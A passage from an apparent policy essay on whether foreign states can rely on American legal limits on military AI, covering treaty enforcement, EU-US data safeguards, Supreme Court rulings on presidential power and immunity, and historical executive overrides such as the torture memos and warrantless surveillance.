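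In February 2005 President George W. Bush told state courts to comply with the ICJ judgment, and a week later the United States withdrew from the protocol that had given the ICJ jurisdiction. Texas refused to reopen the case of José Medellín, who had confessed to taking part in the murder of two girls. In Medellín v. Texas (2008) the Supreme Court sided with Texas, six to three. It agreed that the judgment bound the United States internationally. But under the UN Charter a member only "undertakes to comply" with such judgments, which the Court read as a promise of future action by the government, not an instruction to judges. The president could not make the judgment enforceable alone, and Congress did not pass a law to do so. Texas executed Medellín that August.

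The case is unusual because the president wanted to comply. B would more likely face a president who had ordered the breach and a Congress that might approve of it. Domestic officials can also choose to comply, as Oklahoma's governor did in 2004 when he spared the life of Osbaldo Torres, another of the 51, but he was not obliged to.

If a treaty limited military AI, the Senate could make it enforceable by insisting on text that judges can apply directly, or Congress could pass a matching criminal law, as it did for the treaty banning chemical weapons. Either would give domestic enforcers a stronger legal basis to act, but wouldn't necessarily let B sue.

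### Taking on a duty to other states

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for breaking a treaty. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. Texas's refusal therefore did not excuse the United States.

Breaking a domestic law does not in itself breach international law. The ICJ said so in 1989, when it rejected an American claim against Italy over the seizure of a factory in Sicily. If an American president broke a statute on military AI, B would have a legal complaint only if the same act also broke a duty owed to B. A destructive cyberattack might well break the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, but B's claim would then rest on the Charter rather than on the statute.

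A duty to B would matter in practice even without a court. When one state breaks an obligation to another, the injured state may respond by suspending some of its own obligations, such as trade commitments. B could not justify such a suspension by citing a breach of American domestic law.

States can take on such duties without a treaty. France began testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific in 1966, and in 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the ICJ. In 1974 the French president and his ministers announced several times that the tests planned for that summer would be the last in the atmosphere. The ICJ ruled by nine votes to six that these public statements legally bound France. France had never said it intended to be bound, and no other state had accepted the statements or given anything in return. Since France was bound to stop, the court held that nothing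 remained to decide.

France kept this promise but continued testing underground. When President Jacques Chirac announced a new series of underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the ICJ to reopen the case. The judges refused because the promise had covered only tests in the atmosphere. A public promise not to use AI to disable B's radars might likewise leave B's satellites unprotected.

The ICJ has since been more cautious about reading a binding promise into a public statement. In 1986 it found no binding commitment in a remark to journalists by Mali's president, who had seemed to accept whatever border with Burkina Faso an African commission might recommend. The judges reasoned partly that the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement, as two governments negotiating over AI could. Presidents can also avoid making a binding promise by saying that they do not mean to be bound.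 In 1995 the United States promised, with exceptions, not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it treats the promise as political. Many of those members have long asked for a binding version.

Austria limited itself by domestic law and then notified other states. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France occupied the country after the Second World War. In April 1955 Austrian leaders told Moscow that they would declare permanent neutrality on the Swiss model, and in May the four powers signed a treaty restoring Austria's independence. The treaty did not mention neutrality, which parliament adopted in October through a constitutional law barring Austria from joining military alliances or allowing foreign bases on its territory. The government then sent the law to the states with which it had diplomatic relations and asked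 them to recognise its neutrality. The four powers did so that December.

Lawyers disagree about whether this left Austria free to end its neutrality alone. In practice, Austria has reinterpreted its neutrality without asking the states it notified. It let American military transports through during the 1991 Gulf War, joined the European Union in 1995 despite earlier Soviet misgivings, and amended its constitution to take part in the EU's common foreign policy. But for more than seventy years it has kept the two precise bans, on joining military alliances and hosting foreign bases, while interpreting the vaguer idea of neutrality more loosely. Austria is also almost surrounded by NATO members, so it gets some of the alliance's benefits without joining.

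The United States could copy Austria by passing a law on military AI and formally notifying other governments that it considered itself bound to them. Breaking the law would then also wrong those governments. But B would still need a court to hear its complaint, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the mid-1980s, after Nicaragua sued it for supporting the Contra rebels and mining its harbours. The ICJ ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

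### Europe's reliance on American surveillance limits

The European Union has relied for years on American domestic limits on surveillance, where breaches are also secret. EU law generally forbids companies to send personal data to countries that do not protect it well. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can allow such transfers by deciding that a country's protection is adequate. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, struck down such decisions about the United States in 2015 and 2020, in cases that began with complaints by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. The court objected to the reach of American surveillance and the lack of a remedy for Europeans.

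Washington offered more after the second defeat. In October 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which requires intelligence agencies to collect data only where this is necessary and proportionate. The order also led to the Data Protection Review Court, which hears complaints from people in countries that the attorney general has approved. Approval depends partly on how a country treats Americans' data, so a rival such as China would be unlikely to get it. In July 2023 the European Commission accepted these changes as adequate, creating the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.

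The review court can order an agency to correct a violation, but it doesn't tell complainants whether they were under surveillance. Only two people had complained to it by May 2026, according to *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026). A similar body for military AI might tell B that it had dealt with a complaint without saying whether there had been an attack.

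The framework also relied on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress created to check that counter-terrorism programmes respect privacy. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving only one member, as Just Security's *"Fired" Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board* (2025) describes. Two of those removed, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports that a district judge ordered their reinstatement in May. Six weeks later the D.C. Circuit suspended that order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), finding that the board's statute did not restrict the president's power to remove its members.

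In September 2025 the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, refused a request by the French legislator Philippe Latombe to annul the Commission's decision. The judges assessed American law as it stood when the Commission adopted the decision in 2023, according to the press release, *Protection des données* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). They relied on rules that let only the attorney general remove the review court's members, and only for good cause. *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* (Pingen and Wahl, 2025) reports that the judges also relied on the oversight board's part in choosing those members and regarded the board as independent. By the time of the ruling, the board had lost three members and a court had let the removals stand for the time being.

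The decision also obliges the Commission to monitor American law and lets it suspend the arrangement if the safeguards change. Critics think the safeguards have already changed. Schrems, who founded the privacy group noyb, argued in its *EU-US Data Transfers* (2025) that a president can abolish the review court as easily as Biden created it. Latombe has appealed, objecting among other things that the executive order lets the president secretly update the purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-703/25 P*, 2025). A limit on military AI with a similar clause could change without B knowing.

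On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that presidents may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC polices companies under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The European Commission's decision approving the framework had described the FTC as independent and quoted the statutory limits on removal, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers* (2026). The privacy campaigner Max Schrems called for the Commission to withdraw its decision. On 31 July the EU's data protection authorities asked the Commission to examine the consequences of the ruling, according to Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2026).

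| Safeguard | What it rests on | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what intelligence agencies may collect | Biden's executive order | Trump had not revoked the order by May 2026 |
| Data Protection Review Court | The order and a regulation by the attorney general | It still exists |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Statute | Trump removed three members, and their case continues |
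| Federal Trade Commission | Statute | Presidents can now remove its members at will |

The safeguards that rest on statutes have so far fared worse than those that rest on an order Trump could revoke alone. This may be because revoking the order would make the Commission's decision very hard to defend and disrupt the data transfers of thousands of American companies, whereas removing agency officials lets the Commission say that little has changed. If so, the trade is protecting the executive order better than Congress protected the two agencies. A promise of AI restraint would need a comparable benefit that both governments would lose if the promise failed.

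In November 2026 an EU official said that the Slaughter ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the Data Privacy Framework, not the government's access to data. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports that more than 3,700 organisations take part in the framework, that Latombe's appeal is pending and that Schrems is preparing another challenge.

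### Watching, withholding and finding allies

Since B can't enforce American law, it has to rely on other kinds of pressure. It can follow Congress and the press, as Ikenberry says America's partners did after 1945. Foreigners can also request American government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but since 2002 Congress has barred intelligence agencies from giving records to foreign governments under it.

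B can also withhold something the United States wants, as the EU can with data. A gained 4 by breaking its promise in the earlier example. If other countries could permanently cut off trade worth more than 0.4 to A in every five-year round, A would lose more than it gained. But cutting off trade would hurt those countries too. The European Commission has defended the data framework through two years of changes in Washington, and both earlier arrangements ended because private citizens challenged them in court. A government may need domestic enforcers who can force it to act if its threat to withhold benefits is to be believable.

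Those enforcers may also be American. In the oversight board case, the privacy scholar Peter Swire and 11 members of Congress filed briefs supporting the board's independence, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the board members' lawyer told appeals judges in November that Congress had shown it wanted the board to be independent by moving it out of the president's office. If the board members win, Europeans will benefit from a case they could not have brought.

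Such allies protect foreigners only where their interests overlap. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), American lawyers and journalists whose work involved talking to foreigners abroad challenged a law on the surveillance of such people. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the challengers could not prove that anyone had intercepted their calls. After Edward Snowden's leaks that year, other Americans could show that the government held records of their phone calls. An appeals court found the collection of these records unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended it within weeks. The surveillance of foreigners abroad continued under the law challenged in Clapper.

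An AI attack on B's radars might injure no American, so it is hard to say who would sue. A soldier ordered to take part might refuse and cite the law in his defence. A company might sue if officials punished it for objecting, as Anthropic did in 2026, but it would be suing to protect its own business.

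## Courts as a check on presidential national security power

If a soldier or a company got a case about military AI into an American court, the judges would have to decide whether the president had broken the law and whether they could stop him. American courts have ruled against presidents on national security, even in wartime, but usually weeks or months after the president acted. Since 2024, the Supreme Court has also removed some of the penalties a president might otherwise fear.

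### The steel mills and Jackson's three categories

In April 1952, with American steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. No law allowed this, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. When the mill owners sued Sawyer, a government lawyer told the trial judge that courts were powerless to control the president's emergency powers, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The Supreme Court ruled against the government by six votes to three on 2 June, eight weeks after the seizure, and Truman gave the mills back.

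Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, and his separate opinion has become more influential than the majority's. He sorted presidential acts into three categories according to what Congress had decided. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, because he can draw on Congress's powers as well as his own. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where he and Congress may share authority. His power is weakest when he acts against Congress's wishes. A court can then uphold the act only if the Constitution gives him a power over the subject that Congress cannot limit.

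Jackson's categories explain why a rival should prefer a statute to a presidential pledge. If a president merely promises not to let AI launch nuclear weapons, a successor who breaks the promise acts, at worst, in the zone of twilight, but if Congress has forbidden such launches, the successor acts in the weakest category, as Truman did.

Presidents occasionally win even when they disregard a law. In Zivotofsky v. Kerry, a 2015 case about recognising foreign states, the Court let the president disregard a law on how passports describe Jerusalem. Two of the six justices who ruled against Truman also left room for emergencies. According to vLex's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, Justice Harold Burton withheld his opinion on what a president may do when facing an "imminent invasion or threatened attack", and Justice Tom Clark accepted that a president has extensive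 authority in a grave national emergency. A president would be most tempted to break a law on military AI in such an emergency.

### Deference in security cases

Judges often defer to presidents on national security because presidents know more about it. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), a worker at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy refused him a security clearance. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that a federal employment board could not review the Navy's reasons. It described courts as reluctant to intrude in military affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", so a precise statute ought to reduce that deference.

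A vague statute can increase the president's power. In Trump v. Hawaii (2018) the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, an order restricting entry from several mostly Muslim countries. The law let the president suspend the entry of foreigners whenever he found that it would harm the national interest, and the majority refused to examine his finding closely. If a law on military AI let a president set aside its limits by finding that national security required it, judges would probably not examine that finding closely either.

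### Immunity from prosecution

Jackson's categories help a court decide whether a president acted lawfully. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court considered whether a former president can be prosecuted for what he did in office. A grand jury had indicted Donald Trump for conspiring to overturn the 2020 election, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a six-justice majority.

A former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using his core constitutional powers, which the Constitution gives to the president alone. These include pardoning offenders, removing senior officials and recognising foreign governments. Congress cannot make the use of these powers a crime. For his other official acts he has at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that the charge would pose no "dangers of intrusion on the authority and functions of the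 Executive Branch". The Supreme Court left open whether this immunity is also absolute. He has no immunity for unofficial acts.

The Court then made it harder to show that an act was unofficial. Judges may not consider the president's motives or call an act unofficial merely because it broke a generally applicable law. Even when the charge concerns an unofficial act, prosecutors may not use testimony or private records from the president or his advisers that probe his official acts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett did not join this last rule, so it had only five votes. She objected that in a bribery trial the jury needs to hear about the payment and what the president did in return. The majority answered that prosecutors could still point to the public record. If a contractor bribed a president to put its AI into the nuclear command system, prosecutors could use that record to show that he had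 signed the order, but they could not question his advisers about his reasons.

Roberts's main reason was that a president who feared prison might hesitate when the country needed him to act boldly. In 1982 the Court had protected presidents from damages suits over official acts for a similar reason, and Roberts thought the threat of prison was a far greater deterrent than the threat of damages. He also predicted that without immunity each new president would feel free to prosecute the last one.

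Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution gives legislators a narrow immunity but gives presidents none. Earlier presidents all believed they could face charges after leaving office, and still did their jobs. When Gerald Ford pardoned Richard Nixon in 1974, both men evidently thought Nixon might otherwise stand trial. Sotomayor warned that the ruling would protect a president who ordered Navy commandos to assassinate a political rival. Roberts called this kind of argument fear-mongering based on extreme hypotheticals.

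The opinion lists command of the armed forces among the president's constitutional duties, but does not settle whether military orders are core acts. If they are, Congress cannot punish a president for ordering an illegal use of AI weapons. Otherwise he still has presumptive immunity, and prosecutors would struggle to show that trying him over nuclear command would not intrude on his functions. Barrett's approach gives Congress more room, because she thinks it may sometimes regulate a president's official conduct by criminal law where it shares authority over the subject, provided that the law clearly applies to him. The Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces, so a ban on autonomous launch that named the president would have its best chance under her approach.

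### What the ruling leaves in place, and how a president can weaken it

The ruling covers only the criminal prosecution of presidents. People harmed by a policy can still sue the officials who carry it out, as the mill owners sued Sawyer, and Congress can still impeach and remove a president. Subordinates who break the law on his orders remain liable. In 1799 US Navy captain George Little seized a Danish ship on instructions from President John Adams's administration that went further than the statute allowed. In Little v. Barreme (1804) the Supreme Court held that the instructions did not excuse him and that he was personally liable for damages, though Congress later reimbursed him. Today the government would replace the officer as defendant in most such suits, so criminal charges matter more.

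A president can protect his subordinates from those charges. In the 1980s Congress restricted aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, and officials in Ronald Reagan's administration secretly continued it. The restriction carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors mostly charged the officials with deceiving Congress and obstructing its investigation. In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned six of them, including the former defence secretary Caspar Weinberger, who had not yet stood trial. A president cannot pardon a crime before someone commits it, but he can let people know in advance that he will pardon it. Since pardoning is a core power, the 2024 ruling protects him from prosecution for the pardon itself.

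The president also controls federal prosecutors. The majority held that only the executive may decide which crimes to investigate, and that a president may discuss cases with his attorney general and dismiss one who disagrees. While he remains in office, his subordinates have little to fear from federal prosecutors unless he wants them charged. The Justice Department also maintains that a sitting president cannot be prosecuted.

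Pardons don't apply to impeachment, but removing a president takes a two-thirds vote of the Senate, which has never convicted one. Trump argued in the immunity case that prosecutors could charge a president only after Congress had impeached and convicted him. The Supreme Court rejected this partly because Congress might not be able to "muster the political will".

### How much the immunity ruling changes

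Some scholars think the ruling changes little in practice, especially for military action abroad. Oona Hathaway of Yale titled her 2024 essay about it *For the Rest of the World, the U.S. President Has Always Been Above the Law*. Presidents have ordered drone strikes and wars of doubtful legality for decades without facing charges, and the majority noted that no president before Trump had been criminally charged. Jack Goldsmith, who headed the Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, puts more weight on the ruling's account of the powers Congress cannot limit. That account could affect every dispute over a statute, even when no one is on trial.

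Others think the ruling removed a central deterrent. Akhil Amar, also at Yale, argued in *The Atlantic* that it contradicts the Constitution's text. Retired generals and admirals had told the Court that immunity would endanger military discipline, because a president could give illegal orders without fear of prosecution while troops would still have to refuse them. The ACLU of D.C. had warned that the rule of law would have a "fatal Achilles' heel" if a president could escape all criminal accountability.

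The dispute is over whether a small chance of prison affects what a president does. The majority assumes that it does, since it argued that the threat would make presidents too cautious. Sotomayor wrote that, if the majority was right, the threat had been shaping presidents' decisions since the founding. A rival state has probably lost a small but real safeguard. Few presidents planning an attack can have expected a trial, but their lawyers could warn them of one, and that warning is now weaker.

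### Rulings since 2025

Four of the Court's rulings on presidential power since Trump returned to office bear directly on whether judges could enforce a limit on military AI.

| Ruling | Vote | What the Court held | Time from the president's act to the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump v. CASA, June 2025 | 6–3 | Federal judges probably cannot block a policy for the whole country, only for those who sued | Five months |
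| Trump v. Illinois, December 2025 | 6–3 | The president probably could not use the law he cited to take control of the National Guard in Chicago | Eleven weeks |
| Learning Resources v. Trump, February 2026 | 6–3 | A 1977 law on international emergencies does not let presidents impose tariffs | Ten months for the broadest tariffs |
| Trump v. Slaughter, June 2026 | 6–3 | Congress cannot stop a president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will | Fifteen months |

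The Illinois case shows how quickly judges can act. Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois National Guard on 4 October 2025, citing protests against immigration enforcement. A district judge blocked the deployment on 9 October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025). The troops stayed under federal control but could not deploy. After the Supreme Court left the block in place, Trump announced that he was releasing them.

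In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a law that allowed President Trump to call up the National Guard only if he was unable to enforce federal law with "the regular forces". The majority read this phrase as the regular military and concluded that he had not shown that he could legally use the military to enforce the law in Chicago. It declined to decide whether courts can review a president's findings, so it is unclear how closely a judge would examine a president's claim that national security required him to waive a limit on AI. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, warned that presidents might respond by sending regular troops instead.

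The tariff ruling matters because the president had said that foreign threats justified the tariffs. *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling* (Padfield, 2026) quotes the majority as saying it had no "special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs". The majority still ruled against the president because the statute did not give him the power. But it left open whether importers would get refunds, Howe (2026) reported. The administration imposed replacement tariffs under another law within hours, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. No court could undo an attack on an air defence network in the way that a government can refund a tariff.

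In both of those cases the Court checked a president who claimed powers that Congress had not given him. It has been more willing to side with the president on control of the executive branch. Trump v. Slaughter overruled Humphrey's Executor, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect members of independent commissions from being fired without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will. The same day, in Trump v. Cook, the Court upheld protections for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, citing the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before upheld an injunction against a president's removal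 of an executive officer.

A new board overseeing military AI would have no such tradition behind it, so a president could probably dismiss its members. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require a minimum number of members for a decision. If the law required the board's approval before the military could use a system, a president who dismissed the members would leave nobody to approve it. To use the system, he would have to break the law openly within his own government instead of getting a compliant board's approval.

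A law forbidding autonomous nuclear launch would fall between these two lines of cases. Congress would have spoken clearly, which helped the challengers in the tariff and Guard cases, but the president would be directing his own armed forces. Roberts and Barrett were in the majority in all four rulings in the table, so the outcome might well depend on them or their successors.

### A president who orders an automatic launch system

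Suppose Congress enacts the Senate committee's ban on using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, and a later president fears that a rival's first strike would kill him and his successors before anyone could respond. He orders the Pentagon to connect an AI system that will launch missiles by itself if it detects an attack.

Government lawyers would probably see the order within days. They could tell the president it was illegal and threaten to resign, but he could replace them. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was replacing the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

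Officers and engineers would then need weeks or months to build and test the system. If the military already used AI to advise on launches, which the ban would allow, they might need only hours to remove the step at which a person confirms the advice. Any of them could refuse. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that the military does not have to follow an illegal launch order. But military law presumes that orders are lawful, and anyone who disobeys risks a court-martial. A statute that plainly forbade the system would make refusing much safer, which may be its most useful effect.

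Refusing could still end a career. In November 2025 Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and five other Democrats in Congress released a video reminding service members that they may refuse illegal orders. Trump called it seditious, and Hegseth began proceedings to reduce Kelly's retirement rank, but a federal judge blocked them in February 2026. A junior engineer who refused would not have a senator's protection or lawyers.

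Someone working on the system could also tell Congress or the Pentagon's inspector general, although Trump dismissed the inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. The defence committees could hold hearings within weeks. Cutting off the money would probably take a new law, which the president could veto.

A judge could block the work within days, as in Chicago, if someone with standing knew about the order and sued. Illinois had standing because the president had taken control of its Guard. A foreign rival would face the same obstacles B did over its radars, and courts usually turn away individual members of Congress. In 2016 an Army captain, Nathan Smith, sued over the war against Islamic State, arguing that Congress had not authorised it. Six months later a district judge dismissed the case, ruling that he lacked standing and that the question was political. An appeals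 court ended the case in 2018 without deciding either point, because he was leaving the Army. An engineer facing punishment for refusing to break a precise statute would have a stronger claim, but after CASA the judge might protect only that engineer, and somebody else could finish the work.

Once the system was running, nobody could stop a launch in time. A missile fired from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, but the AI might decide within seconds of detecting it. An ordinary launch order needs people to carry it out, including the missile crews who must turn their keys together, and an automatic system would remove these last people who could refuse.

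If the system never launched and the public learned of it, Congress could act quickly. In January 2021 the House impeached Trump one week after the attack on the Capitol, but the Senate voted a month later, after he had left office, and acquitted him. A later administration could charge the officials who built the system only if the law carried a criminal penalty, which the Senate committee's draft does not. Even then, the president could pardon them all on his last day in office, and his successor could do little more than switch the system off.

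## Executive override and emergency powers

A president who orders an automatic launch system despite a clear ban needs people who will break the law with him. Presidents have usually avoided that problem through executive override, which means escaping a legal limit without having it repealed. The table gives an American example of each main method.

| Method | Limit the president escaped | Duration | How the public learned | What ended it | Punishment |
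|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | The ban on torture | August 2002 to June 2004, though the CIA used the methods until 2007 | A leak to the press | The Justice Department withdrew its memo | None for its authors or those who relied on it |
| Secret non-compliance | The warrant rule for surveillance | October 2001 to January 2007 | A newspaper report in December 2005 | A court took over supervision, then Congress loosened the law | None |
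| Narrow definition | The 60-day limit on unauthorised hostilities, in Libya | May to October 2011 | The administration announced its argument | The Libyan regime fell | None |
| Emergency declaration | Congress's refusal to fund a border wall | February 2019 to January 2021 | The president declared it openly | A new president ended it | None |

### A secret reading of the torture statute

A 1994 law makes torture by American officials abroad a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, or by death if the victim dies. In 2002 the CIA wanted to use harsher interrogation methods on Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner it believed was a senior al-Qaeda leader. The government asked the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch normally treats as binding, what the law allowed. The office replied on 1 August with a memo that John Yoo mainly drafted and his superior, Jay Bybee, signed.

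The memo concluded that torture "covers only extreme acts", according to Document Afterlives, an online archive at the City University of New York. To count as torture, physical pain had to match the pain of organ failure or death. A CIA document in The Torture Database records that causing severe pain also had to be the interrogator's "precise objective", so an interrogator who foresaw the pain but was seeking information might be innocent. If a method did break the statute, necessity or self-defence might justify it. A second memo, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), approved the plan for Abu Zubaydah, which included waterboarding, a form of near-drowning. Interrogators waterboarded him at least 83 times that month.

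The new reading also changed what the United States owed other countries. In a letter dated the same day, the Office of Legal Counsel (2002) noted that the United States had ratified the UN convention against torture on the understanding that torture had the same meaning as in the statute, so conduct that complied with the statute also complied with the convention. The letter added that there was "no international court to review the conduct of the United States". The convention's other members could not know that lawyers in Washington had narrowed the promise. An AI treaty that borrowed its definitions from an American statute would have the same weakness.

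The memo leaked in June 2004, soon after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Jack Goldsmith, by then head of the office, withdrew it that month. A replacement in December rejected the narrow definition but said in a footnote that the office's earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would not change. Secret memos approved the methods again in 2005. Congress banned cruel treatment that December, but the CIA used the methods as late as November 2007, and President Obama barred them in January 2009.

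Justice Department ethics investigators found that Bybee and Yoo had committed professional misconduct. Truthout's *The Torture Memo John Yoo Should Have Written* recounts that a senior official overruled them and found only "poor judgment". By then Bybee was a federal appeals judge. The 2005 law gave interrogators a defence if they had reasonably relied on legal advice. Prosecutors closed their last investigation in 2012 without charges. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who had spoken publicly about the waterboarding, went to prison for disclosing a colleague's name to a journalist.

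That defence weakens the protection a clear statute gives to people who refuse illegal orders. An engineer who would refuse to break a published ban on AI attacks may go along once a government lawyer shows him an opinion saying the ban doesn't apply.

### Surveillance without warrants

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) requires the government to get a special court's approval before it wiretaps people in the United States for intelligence purposes. Congress made that law and the criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" of such surveillance and set a penalty of up to five years in prison for violations. In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to ignore FISA. The agency intercepted international calls and emails without warrants when it suspected one party of terrorist links, and collected records of Americans' communications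 in bulk.

Congress was amending FISA that same month, so Bush could have asked for this power. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales later said members of Congress had advised him that such a change would be difficult, if not impossible, to pass. Once the programme was public, the administration argued that Congress had already permitted it by authorising force against al-Qaeda in September 2001.

The most effective resistance came from inside the government. In March 2004 James Comey, acting attorney general while John Ashcroft was in hospital, refused to certify the programme because Goldsmith's office could find no legal basis for part of it. White House officials then asked Ashcroft at his bedside, and he refused too. Bush renewed the programme without the department's signature, but changed it after Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign. The rest of the programme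 continued for almost three more years.

Voters learned of the surveillance too late to respond in the 2004 presidential election. The New York Times had a version of the story before the vote but held it for more than a year at the administration's request. In January 2007 the government brought the interceptions under the FISA court, and in 2008 Congress allowed much of the surveillance without individual warrants and shielded from lawsuits the telephone companies that had helped. These changes did more to end the secrecy than to change the conduct, because Congress mostly rewrote the law to match what the agency had been doing.

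The courts did little to constrain the executive. One appeals court dismissed a challenge for lack of proof, as the Supreme Court later did in Clapper. An Islamic charity had better evidence because officials had accidentally sent it a classified document. It won damages in 2010, but another appeals court reversed the award in 2012 on grounds of sovereign immunity.

### Whom the president must tell

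The White House briefed a few members of Congress on the surveillance. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter in July 2003 saying that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. He kept a sealed copy. Members of Congress have constitutional immunity for what they say in congressional proceedings, and Senator Mike Gravel relied on it in 1971 to read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. None of the members briefed on the surveillance used that immunity to disclose it.

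Similar rules would govern a secret AI attack carried out as a covert action, an operation meant to influence conditions abroad without revealing the American role. The president must approve a covert action in writing and normally tell the two intelligence committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances he can limit this notice to eight leaders of Congress. If he gives no prior notice, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. Congress tightened these rules in 1991 because President Reagan had ordered the CIA not to report arms sales to Iran. Congress learned of the sales about ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine exposed them. Even then, President George H. W. Bush claimed constitutional authority to delay notice beyond a few days.

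A presidential finding cannot authorise a breach of a statute, but this limit offers little protection if a secret legal opinion has already narrowed the statute. Covert action law also excludes traditional military activities, and in 2018 Congress declared that clandestine military cyber operations count as such activities. For the most sensitive of these operations, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours afterwards. If the armed forces shut down B's radars, the law might therefore not require notice to Congress until after the radars had failed.

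Special access programmes, which restrict information more tightly than ordinary classification, could hide the weapon itself. Normally the Pentagon reports on them every year and gives the defence committees 30 days' notice before starting a new one. If the defence secretary waives the full report, only the chair and senior minority member of each committee hear of the programme. They can object in private or try to cut its budget, but they would reveal the programme if they explained why to their colleagues.

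### The meaning of "hostilities"

Presidents can also escape a limit openly. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to withdraw forces from "hostilities" within 60 days of reporting them, or of the date a report was due, unless Congress authorises the operation. The president can take up to 30 more days to withdraw safely. The law does not define hostilities.

In March 2011 the United States and its allies began bombing Libya under a UN mandate to protect civilians. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on hostilities without congressional approval ran out on 20 May, but American aircraft and drones kept striking. In June the Obama administration argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, said that the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, escalation was unlikely and the military means were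 modest. The acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel and the Pentagon's chief lawyer both disagreed, according to press reports, but Obama adopted Koh's view. The House refused to authorise the operation, and on the same day voted down a proposal to cut off most of its funding. Ten members sued, and a judge dismissed the case for lack of standing. The operation ended in October without American combat deaths.

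Koh's reasoning would apply readily to AI weapons. The less an attack endangers the attacker's own forces, the easier it is to argue that those forces are not in hostilities, even if the other side loses its air defences.

The war with Iran has tested the law much harder. American and Israeli strikes began on 28 February 2026, and Trump reported them on 2 March, so the 60-day deadline fell on 1 May. That day he wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated", citing a ceasefire in April. Anderson (2026) points out in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* that earlier presidents had also treated separate rounds of strikes as separate hostilities, each with its own 60 days. But they had done so for actions they could plausibly present as independent. In this case American ships were blockading Iranian ports and had fired on an Iranian vessel on 19 April, and the law also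 covers situations where hostilities are clearly imminent.

The ceasefire collapsed in July. The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026) reported that Trump told Congress hostilities had resumed on 7 July, which on his reading opened a new 60-day window. That reading would let a president fight for 59 days, pause, and then start another 60-day window. The second window closed in September, but the blockade was still in place in early December. Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls it a war, then a 'military conflict.'* (2026) describes how officials have avoided the word "war". In September Vice President JD Vance said that major combat had lasted only about six weeks and that he "wouldn't call it a war right now".

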